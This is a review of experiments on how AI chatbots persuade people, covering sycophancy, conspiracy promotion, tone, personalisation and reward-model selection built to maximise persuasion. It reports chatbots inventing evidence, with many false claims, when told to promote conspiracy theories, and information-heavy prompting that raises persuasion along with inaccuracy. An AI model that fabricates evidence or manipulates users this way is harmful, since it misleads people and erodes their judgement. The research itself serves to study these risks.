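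A chatbot's agreement can also affect how people judge their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. Some of that difference may have arisen because the non-sycophantic chatbot made people doubt themselves.

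### Whether disagreement backfires

An argument backfires when it pushes people further from the position it defends. Individual cases are easy to find but prove little. If opinion changes in the experiment by Eder and colleagues were normally distributed, nearly four in ten participants moved away from the chatbot's side, but many of them may just have answered a little differently the second time. To show backfire, researchers need a group that moves away from the chatbot's side on average, compared with similar people who didn't hear its arguments.

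*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) offers only tentative evidence of backfire. In the study, 336 people discussed defence spending with chatbots that appealed to political values. From the conversations, the researchers concluded that people with more extreme views may become entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. They describe this finding as exploratory, and in the quantitative analysis the chatbots did significantly influence attitudes.

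A challenge to someone's opinion seems most likely to backfire when it comes from a political opponent and concerns an issue that matters to them. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) included this situation in an experiment with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants chose an issue that was important to them and wrote down their position. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 then posed as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

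Participants' own positions did not detectably soften or harden in any group relative to people who talked with an agreeing member of their own party. This is weaker evidence against backfire than it seems, because people rated their agreement with a summary of their own statement, which they had checked and could edit. Most presumably began near the top of the scale and had little room to become firmer. The procedure may also have discouraged softening, since that meant retreating from something they had just written. Talking with an agreeing member of the other party did make people feel warmer towards that party, by 4.27 points relative to the comparison group, but the difference was no longer significant a month later.

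Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, found that people moved towards a chatbot's side even when they were defending their own. Some of the 527 American participants argued for their real opinion against a chatbot, while others argued against their real opinion and the chatbot defended it. The first group moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the opposing side. The participants' task changed along with the chatbot's, so this difference can't be attributed to the chatbot's stance alone. But people who defended their opinion against a chatbot also moved 0.43 standard deviations further than people who defended it in an essay, although only 58 people wrote essays of any kind.

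Among people who defended their own opinion, combative debates narrowed the gap between their feelings towards political allies and opponents about as much as friendly discussions did. The researchers had expected the debates to make people defensive and more hostile to their opponents.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 48 percent of people who at first opposed the AI's position came to support it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to different groups of human persuaders. People can also resist a chatbot without becoming more opposed to its position. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people were less persuaded if they had first read that ChatGPT might be politically biased. Present evidence suggests that backfire isn't the usual response to a chatbot that disagrees, though it may happen to some people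 with firm views.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compares arguments for and against a claim among people who were undecided about it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure of and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and it was allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The table shows the average change in belief and, when the chatbot argued for the theory, the share of its supporting claims that an automated fact-check rated false.

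| Chatbot | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When the chatbots could lie, arguing for the theory was not consistently more or less persuasive than arguing against it. In the first experiment, the two effects differed by 1.5 points (interval −1.0 to 4.0). In the fourth, Claude changed people's opinions more when it argued for the theory, while Gemini changed them more when it argued against it.

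Costello and colleagues left out a control group because belief had barely changed in the control groups of earlier experiments. That was reasonable, but even a small drift would distort the comparison between arguing for a theory and arguing against it. If belief would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as it did in the control group of *Just the Facts*, the effects in the first experiment would be 15.0 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and 10.7 points when it argued against it. The drift was probably smaller, because the people in *Just the Facts* started with stronger beliefs.

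The average changes were similar, but individual changes followed different patterns. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for the theory more often produced small changes. They seem to have persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while arguments against it led a smaller number to abandon it more completely.

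People rated the chatbot more highly when it promoted the theory. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot, and found it more informative and collaborative. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after it promoted the theory and by 0.37 after it debunked it. This difference was small, and only marginal in the second experiment. One reason may be that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the debunking chatbot challenged their judgement. The paper also reports higher ratings for debunking in a pooled analysis, but this contradicts its discussion and the figures for the individual experiments, and may be a mistake.

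The new beliefs were easy to undo. After the conversation, the researchers told people that the chatbot might have used false information, and a second chatbot with access to the transcript rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. But people misled by a chatbot in ordinary use are unlikely to get an immediate correction or be told that the chatbot probably misled them.

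### Accuracy and what people share

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when arguing for a theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when arguing against one barely changed. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't try to, and often argued against it instead. Participants' belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations.

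Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to these conversations, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64 percent of the standard model's, or roughly 7.7 points. By that estimate, a little over half of the total drop in effect came from conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions but made a less persuasive case.

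The asymmetry in this experiment probably arose because a chatbot that had to be accurate had more evidence against the theories than for them. The fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The chatbot could still mislead with accurate claims by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as an agreeing chatbot can mislead someone by choosing which towns to mention.

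GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved like the accurate version of GPT-4o without being told to. Although the researchers told it to promote the theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 percent. Average belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the same instructions in at least 88 percent of conversations.

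The last experiment also asked people to write an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of participants who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in its favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, neither quite statistically significant, and by about 4 with Gemini.

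Differences in belief can't explain this gap, because the chatbot changed private belief by similar amounts in both directions. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about spreading a claim that might be false, perhaps because doing so could damage their reputation. The same caution may have affected what participants were willing to tell the researchers, since nobody posted anything.

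## Experiments that change the delivery and keep the side fixed

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers varied a chatbot's delivery style, for instance by making it gloomy or cheerful, but kept it arguing for the same side. Tone often changed how much people trusted or liked a chatbot, but usually had no detectable effect on what they chose. Connecting arguments to the user's own circumstances had the clearest effect on choices, though this is partly a change in what the chatbot says.

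Most of these experiments were too small to rule out modest effects. A study that splits 360 people into two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, a whole conversation moved opinions by only about 0.2 standard deviations, and a change of tone presumably has a smaller effect.

### Holding the claims constant

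A clean test of delivery presents the same claims in different wording. For example, if two chatbots argue for closing the street outside a school to cars, both should give the same accident figures and the same estimate of the delay to drivers, so that only the tone differs.

Suppose a researcher tells one chatbot to argue plainly and another to tell stories. In five minutes, the plain chatbot gives twelve facts. The storytelling chatbot spends much of its time on a story about a girl who narrowly escaped a speeding van, and gives only five facts. Each fact moves the average user's opinion by half a point on a scale from 0 to 100, and the story itself moves it by two points.

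- Plain chatbot: 12 × 0.5 = 6 points.
- Storytelling chatbot: 5 × 0.5 + 2 = 4.5 points.

The researcher would wrongly conclude that stories make a chatbot less persuasive, when the story helped and the chatbot persuaded less because it left out facts. An instruction to be warm can make warmth look more persuasive than it is. If users enjoy the conversation and stay long enough to hear sixteen facts, their opinions will move eight points even if warmth itself has no effect.

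Marusich and colleagues cite work by Pauli and colleagues in which prompts for different persuasive styles produced texts of very different lengths. Limiting the length doesn't fully solve the problem, because a limit can itself make the text less persuasive.

To test whether tone itself changes users' opinions, researchers can fix the evidence in advance, instruct the chatbot to use nothing else, and check the transcripts. This is safer than counting the claims in each conversation afterwards and adjusting for them statistically, because the count depends partly on the user. People who ask more questions hear more facts, and they may also be easier to persuade. A company that only wants to know which of two prompts works better may not need this control.

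### Emotional appeals for a charity

Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, had 344 people in the United Kingdom and the European Union chat for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, was either optimistic or pessimistic. Some participants first saw a picture of a polar bear and her cubs in peaceful or alarming surroundings, and others saw none. Everyone then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give.

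People trusted the optimistic chatbot more, felt closer to it and thought it more competent. They gave €5.42 on average after talking to it and €4.82 after talking to the pessimistic chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The spread of the donations implies a 95 percent interval for the difference of about −€0.17 to €1.37, so optimism could have raised donations by more than a euro or done nothing. The pictures didn't raise donations, and people who saw none gave more than people who saw the alarming one.

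Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, ran a similar experiment with 360 people and eight chatbots, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional in its appeals. Donations did not differ significantly among the eight (*p* = 0.07). This time the pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more money, a difference of borderline significance, although participants rated them 0.22 points less trustworthy and 0.37 points less competent. Rational chatbots scored 0.36 points higher on competence than emotional ones but didn't raise detectably more money.

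Optimism improved ratings in both experiments, but donations were higher with optimism in one and lower in the other. Neither donation result is a good reason to think that a hopeful or a gloomy tone raises more money.

In the second experiment, participants donated €0.92 more for each additional point they gave the chatbot for competence, and another €0.97 for each additional point of trust. They gave these ratings after deciding how much to donate, so generous people may have rated the chatbot highly to justify their donation, rather than donating more because it seemed competent and trustworthy. If the ratings did drive donations, the pessimistic chatbots, which scored 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 lower on competence, should have raised about €0.55 less per person (0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92). They raised slightly more instead, so the ratings alone don't explain the donations, though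 pessimism might have made up the loss in some other way, for example by making people feel guilty.

The eight chatbots also differed in what they told people. Rational chatbots had instructions to cite statistics and research, and emotional ones to tell personal stories. Pessimistic chatbots had to dwell on loss and death, and optimistic ones on successes. All of them were allowed to make up realistic data and stories. A 50-word limit on replies controlled their length, but participants still heard different evidence, so the experiment compares whole styles of appeal and can't isolate the effect of emotional wording.

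Both experiments also lacked a group that decided without talking to a chatbot. None of the chatbots may have raised donations, in which case the tone had no persuasive effect to strengthen or weaken.

### Matching the user's personality or circumstances

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, controlled the evidence much more tightly. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The researchers chose real companies that could defensibly be ranked in any order, and hid their names. They assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings to argue for, in rotation, regardless of what the participant thought.

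The experiment varied two kinds of personalisation. For half of the participants, the chatbot matched its style to their answers on a personality questionnaire, so a strong extrovert got an energetic chatbot that used exclamation marks and emojis. The other half got plain sentences in a flat tone. Independently of this, half of the participants got arguments that the chatbot connected to details of their lives, such as their job, age, income or household.

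In every version, the chatbot could use only the figures and arguments on the companies' profile cards, and it followed the same six steps, from announcing its ranking to summing up. Rahman and colleagues had another AI model check all 240 transcripts, and the versions covered about the same share of the evidence. A check with a second model gave the same result.

| Outcome | Flat style | Matched style | General arguments | Arguments fitted to the user |
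|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Ranking moved towards the chatbot's (at most 4) | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Likelihood of investing moved towards the chatbot's ranking (at most 200) | 29.2 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.6 |

On the ranking measure, swapping two neighbouring companies counts as 2. Fitted arguments added 0.5, equivalent to one participant in four making an extra swap towards the chatbot's order. Matching the style did not move people closer to the chatbot's ranking. It may have led more people to change their ranking at all, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

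The third row of the table is a reason for caution about the fitted arguments. Participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company from 0 to 100, and on this finer measure the fitted arguments made no difference. If they were considerably more persuasive, the ratings would probably show some effect. They might still have changed the order of companies that participants saw as nearly equal, without much changing anyone's view of the companies.

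Fitting an argument to someone's life also changes more than the delivery. "This company's earnings are steady" and "this company's earnings are steady, which suits someone close to retirement" rest on the same figure, but the second gives the listener an extra reason to care about it. The experiment let this reasoning vary while keeping the evidence constant.

The test of style was weaker than the test of fitted arguments, because participants noticed the style less. They rated how well the chatbot's way of communicating suited them at 5.23 out of 7 when it matched their personality and 4.72 when it was flat. Their ratings of how well it tailored its arguments to their situation differed by more than four times as much, at 5.57 with fitted arguments and 3.39 without. A more noticeable change of style might have had a larger effect. A rough calculation rules out a benefit from matched style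 of more than about 0.4 on the ranking measure, but a smaller benefit could still be useful. Because the matched style was compared with a flat tone, not a clashing personality, even a clear effect could have come from its liveliness alone.

The fitted arguments changed people's rankings, but neither kind of personalisation detectably changed how trustworthy, intelligent or likeable the chatbot seemed. In the charity experiments, by contrast, tone changed ratings but didn't reliably change donations. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Ruijten that people rated a system better when its style matched their personality, but weren't more persuaded by it.

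### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A chatbot might persuade better if it could follow changes in a person's mood during a conversation. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tried this with 24 participants, who wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each participant had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participant had chosen as their own. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements, with instructions to guess the participant's state and pick a suitable tone. Participants didn't know this until halfway through the session.

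Opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale when the chatbot had the measurements. That is equivalent to 9.5 percentage points, with an interval from about 1 to 18. Participants moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and in 12 of 46 without them. Before they learned about the sensing, they also rated the adaptive chatbot more persuasive, at 3.75 out of 7 compared with 2.33.

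This is the only experiment here in which changing the delivery seems to have greatly raised both opinion change and ratings. Nearly ten points would be a remarkably large effect for tone alone, and 24 people are too few to establish it. Each participant discussed a different topic in each conversation, so chance differences between topics could have contributed.

The adaptive chatbot also asked questions less often. About 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent of the ordinary chatbot's. Both were limited to two sentences per reply, so asking fewer questions may have left the adaptive one more room for claims. Wei and colleagues found no reliable difference in length, but they don't report how many claims each version made.

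It is also unclear whether the measurements helped, because the adaptive chatbot had extra instructions as well as extra data. In a preliminary test, human judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6 percent of their judgements when the model had both, but in only 15 percent when it had the instructions alone. The instructions therefore needed data to produce much adaptation, but the data may not have had to be accurate. A chatbot given another person's heart rate could also have varied its tone. If it had persuaded people just as well, that would suggest that tracking the user's own body did not add to the effect.

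### Questions and forceful wording

Earlier studies found that debating with an AI made people think more critically than passive prompts did. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) compared eight other ways of giving advice, each written by hand and presented as a separate adviser. Ninety-eight participants judged whether 40 general-knowledge claims were true, and could ask for advice before settling on an answer. One adviser stated the relevant fact, one reasoned step by step, and one asked a probing question. Others challenged the participant's assumptions, left out key details or added absurd remarks.

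Participants changed their answers 62.8 percent of the time after the probing question and 79.8 percent of the time after the plain fact. The changes after a question made answers worse nearly as often as they made them better, and accuracy didn't improve. Participants spent 18 seconds longer on each claim with the question than with the plain fact.

The questions gave people less information, which may partly explain why questioning did poorly at informing and persuading them in these results. For the claim that Phil Knight created the company ASICS, the relevant fact was that he co-founded Nike. The questioning adviser asked how Nike and ASICS are connected, which helps only someone who already knows the answer. Each adviser also had a different set of five claims, so one adviser could have done worse than another because its claims were harder.

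Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which advisers improved their accuracy. Their favourite adviser drew attention to plausible but tangential details and did not significantly improve their accuracy. They disliked the adviser that challenged their assumptions, and several complained that it confused them. Confidence rose after every kind of advice, including the kinds that didn't make answers more accurate.

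In the headset experiment, too, the chatbot that asked fewer questions was more persuasive. Neither experiment varied the number of questions alone, so this is only weak evidence that statements persuade better than questions.

Marusich and colleagues tested whether more forceful wording makes people follow an AI's judgement. Their 320 participants read short descriptions of people and predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. They saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The predictions were the same in each condition, and the explanations were similar in length and difficulty.

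People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. More persuasive wording did not increase this further, and people seemed to follow the AI less often when the wording was extreme. The explanations didn't make people more accurate, because people followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Participants were judging strangers and had no prior opinion to defend, so forceful wording might work differently in a political argument.

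### Confidence and warmth

Both confidence and caution could plausibly make a speaker more persuasive. People may assume that a confident speaker is well informed. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people answering a quiz received advice from a human or a language model. The models were more persuasive, and the humans hedged about 40 percent more often. But hedging can also make a listener less inclined to argue. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes a guide for scoring conversations that gives credit for phrases such as "I think" and "it depends", because they show that the speaker doesn't treat the claim as absolute.

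The quiz result doesn't show that confidence was the cause, because the models and humans also differed in other ways, including how often they used repetition and similar rhetorical devices. Confidence often changes along with content. For example, the sales chatbots in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) praised sponsored books and added warnings about the others.

The second charity experiment came closer to testing the effect of confidence. Genç and colleagues told the authoritative chatbots to avoid words such as "perhaps" and "might", to ask fewer questions, and to say "we" more often than "I". Donations to authoritative and submissive chatbots did not differ significantly. But this is weak evidence about confidence either way, because a text analysis of sample conversations found no reliable difference in how much certainty the two kinds of chatbot expressed.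 In a separate check with 193 people, only 59 percent correctly identified the chatbot's manner. When a submissive chatbot was also optimistic, fewer than a quarter recognised it as submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident.

In earlier work that Rahman and colleagues describe, Ruijten did find that a system with a dominant style persuaded people more, although they liked it less. Dominance is not quite the same as confidence, since a speaker can be sure of the facts without being pushy.

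A better test of confidence would put "I'm certain that" or "I think that" in front of the same sentences. Researchers would have to keep the hedge out of the claim itself. "The street closure may prevent accidents" is a weaker claim than "the street closure will prevent accidents", so someone who comes away less convinced may be responding to the content rather than the delivery. Style and content can't be fully separated here, because a hedge also tells the listener how strong the evidence is.

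The evidence on warmth is just as indirect. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, the warmer, extroverted chatbot had no detectable advantage. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports an experiment about eating habits in which some conversations included a second AI agent that the persuader could convince. When the persuader convinced this agent, participants' attitudes changed by 0.425 points more if an icebreaker had come first.

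The icebreaker may have worked by creating warmth, but it also gave people more time with the agents and may have made the second agent's change of mind more influential. Among people who had the icebreaker, attitudes changed by 0.625 points more when the second agent changed its mind than when it kept its position. Friendly small talk could strengthen the influence of an agent's example without making the arguments more convincing.

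### Conversation, single messages and voice

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, tested whether a live conversation persuades people more than a written message. They asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no questions about policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. A quarter of the participants discussed the questions with a GPT-4 bot on Telegram, and a quarter read one paragraph from a bot on each question. The other half chatted with a person or read paragraphs written by one. Participants changed 19.2 percent of their answers after chatting with the bot and 18.4 percent after reading its paragraphs. Havin and Kleinman conclude that a conversation is no more persuasive than a message.

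*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports the opposite result in experiments with British adults. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points (41 percent) further than a single message from the same model. With the later model GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points (52 percent). These figures imply that a message moved people about 7 points and a conversation about 10.

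The two results conflict less than they seem to. Each group in the Hebrew experiment had only 50 people and 250 answers. Even if all the answers were independent, the interval for the difference between conversation and message would run from about −6 to +8 percentage points. If the conversation changed 41 percent more answers than the message did, the difference would be 7.5 points, which is just inside that range.

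The advantage would probably look even smaller on Havin and Kleinman's measure. Some participants would have changed an answer without any persuasion, and the experiment had no control group to estimate how many. The bot's opinions were also random, so it often agreed with the participant and had no answer to change. Their experiment is therefore too small to contradict the British one.

The British result doesn't show that interaction itself persuades, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which gave the chatbot time to make more arguments as well as to answer objections. A stricter test would take all the claims a chatbot made in one person's conversation and give them to someone else as a single text. If the conversation still persuaded more, the difference would have to come from the exchange, for instance from hearing one's own objection answered. Genç and colleagues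 cite research by Zarouali and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to agree with news articles when a chatbot delivered them than when they read them on a website.

A short video can persuade people as much as a conversation with a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compares the two on three political issues, using real campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds and conversations in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically wrote 281 words. On average, the videos were almost exactly as persuasive as the conversations. The videos had pictures, sound and different arguments, so the comparison can't show what any one of these contributed.

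Voice could also matter, since speech conveys emotion and confidence through pitch and pace. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which people used ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. The researchers measured whether people would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal matters, not whether they adopted the AI's opinions. In the headset experiment, every conversation was spoken, so there were no text conversations for comparison.

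An opinion experiment could use the same three versions of ChatGPT, but it would have to allow for the speed of speech. Most people read faster than a voice assistant talks, so if every conversation lasts five minutes, listeners will get fewer claims than readers. Giving both groups the same claims would mean that listeners spend longer with the chatbot.

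## Large experiments that separate information from rhetoric

Experiments with a few hundred people can easily miss the effect of a chatbot's delivery. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI) and several other institutions have run much larger experiments. They found that chatbots changed opinions most when instructed to supply facts and evidence. Storytelling, appeals to moral values and attentive listening either added nothing or made chatbots less persuasive. A chatbot was also more persuasive than champion debaters, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

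Telling chatbots to supply facts also led them to make more false claims. Most of the opinion change disappeared within months. Giving people facts about an issue was the least effective way to get them to sign a petition about it.

### Eight ways to argue

The largest of these projects is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, three experiments with 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated one of 707 political statements from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. One statement was that the police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public spaces. A control group talked with a chatbot about something unrelated, such as cats or iPhones.

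The researchers randomly gave each persuading chatbot one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as it could, and the other seven each added a strategy from earlier research. The table shows each strategy's effect in percentage points relative to the basic instruction, and the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation.

| Strategy | What the chatbot had to do | Effect, all experiments | Effect, third experiment | Claims, third experiment |
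|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with facts and evidence new to the user | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Show that people like the user agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
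| Storytelling | Tell personal stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the issue to the user's values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Chatbots given the basic instruction moved opinions by 8.34 points relative to the control group. Those given the information instruction moved them by 10.60 points, or 27 percent more. Deep canvassing, the weakest strategy, moved opinions by nearly 7 points, so the choice of strategy mattered much less than whether the chatbot argued for the position.

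Deep canvassing comes from door-to-door campaigns, where canvassers listen at length before they offer any argument. Conversations in these experiments averaged seven turns, so a chatbot that used its first few for questions had few left for arguments. People may also find an AI's listening less sincere than a person's. The storytelling chatbots had a similar handicap, because they had to tell stories about people they had supposedly just spoken to online. The researchers therefore conclude only that these strategies were weaker than information when a chatbot used them, not that they are weak in general.

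### How claims relate to opinion change

In these experiments, information density means the number of fact-checkable claims a chatbot makes in one conversation. GPT-4o listed such claims in every message, whether or not they were true, leaving out common knowledge. For example, this invented message contains two, both in its second sentence: "Everyone deserves a warm home. Loft insulation cuts the average heating bill by a fifth, and a third of homes still have none." Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 real messages, and their average count correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

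Strategies that produced more claims generally persuaded people more. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change (interval 0.23 to 0.38). Across the strategies, the number of claims and opinion change correlated at 0.77, but the interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight strategies. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44 percent of the differences in persuasiveness across all the combinations of model, training, strategy and personalisation they tested, and 75 percent among models with their developers' own training.

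Some results from the third experiment don't fit this account well. Chatbots that appealed to social norms made nearly three times as many claims as those with the basic instruction, but persuaded people slightly less. Presumably many of those claims were about what other people think, which may be a weaker reason to change one's mind than evidence about the policy. The information chatbots made 17.5 more claims than the basic ones. At 0.30 points per claim, they should have been 5.2 points more persuasive, but the difference was only 2.8, perhaps because later claims add less than earlier ones.

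Another difficulty is that the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. The information instruction also told chatbots to sound clear and authoritative, use analogies, break complex material into small pieces and avoid emotional appeals. Any of these features of delivery could have contributed to the effect.

### Training, model size and personal details

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. In one method, they selected 9,270 conversations that had changed opinions more than expected and trained models to imitate them. This added 0.26 points to the effect, a gain indistinguishable from zero.

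The other method used a reward model, a second AI that scores possible replies. The researchers took 56,283 earlier conversations, cut each one off at successive turns, and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from the part it had seen how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They then used it to choose the chatbot's replies in new conversations. Suppose a user objects that insulation costs too much. The chatbot drafts 12 replies, perhaps one about grants, one about savings and one about a neighbour's experience. The reward model predicts how persuasive the conversation will be after each, and the user sees only the reply with the highest score. This process repeats at each turn. In the third experiment, the chatbot drafted 20 replies each time.

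This selection added 2.32 points to the effect of two open models from Meta's Llama family. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, improved by 51 percent, from 5.9 points to 9.0. That made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their drafts were more alike, which gave the reward model less to choose from.

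The reward model seems to have selected replies for something besides the number of claims. It raised the Llama models' count by only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The 0.30 figure comes from the comparison of strategies and may not hold exactly for training, but the shortfall is large. The selected replies may have contained more relevant facts, or put the same facts more persuasively. The count can't distinguish these possibilities, so delivery could explain more of this result than of the differences between strategies.

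Larger models were more persuasive, with the effect rising by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are equally large. That difference is greater than the 3.2 points they estimate for a hundredfold increase in computing power. How a developer trains a model to converse after its initial training can therefore matter more than the model's size, at least among these models, which all date from May 2025 or earlier.

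Using personal information about users made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. In the first experiment, some chatbots received the user's initial rating and written explanation. In the later ones, the researchers used details such as age, education and party to train chatbots or choose replies. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Rahman and colleagues found a clearer benefit when a chatbot connected investment arguments to people's lives, but only on one of their two main measures. The political result applies only to information supplied in advance. All the chatbots could adapt their arguments to what users wrote during the conversation, which may already provide some of the benefit of personalisation.

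### The loss of accuracy

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human fact-checkers on a sample of the claims. Overall, 81 percent of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

Accuracy fell when they told chatbots to rely on information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78 percent with other instructions to 62 percent. For Grok 3, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, it dropped from 73 to 45 percent. Because the information chatbots also made more claims, the number of false ones grew much faster than these percentages suggest:

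- With other instructions, GPT-4o made about 9.4 claims per conversation, of which roughly 2 were inaccurate.
- With the information instruction, it made about 27.8 claims, of which roughly 10 or 11 were inaccurate.

Users of the information chatbot therefore received more than twice as many accurate claims, but about five times as many inaccurate ones. The most persuasive combinations of model, training, instruction and personalisation moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Of the claims they made, 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent for the average combination.

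False claims may have made these chatbots persuasive, or may just have been a by-product of making so many claims. To test this, the researchers told one model that it was free to invent evidence. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information instruction. But its share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two versions were too similar for a strong test. In the other data, among chatbots that made the same total number of claims, those that made more false claims were not more persuasive.

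This suggests that false claims were mostly a by-product, at least for ordinary political questions where each side can make plenty of true claims. A chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory, as in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, has far fewer true claims to make and may depend more on false ones.

### Slowing a chatbot to human speed

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Results varied widely between the studies, which tested earlier generations of models, so the average is a poor guide to what a current model can do in a long conversation.

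*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people with strong reasons to do well. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after a text conversation, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI used the information strategy. It moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and researched them for about eight hours, and they could win up to £1,000.

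Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's opinion, and look up what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54 percent more claims, but their improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant.

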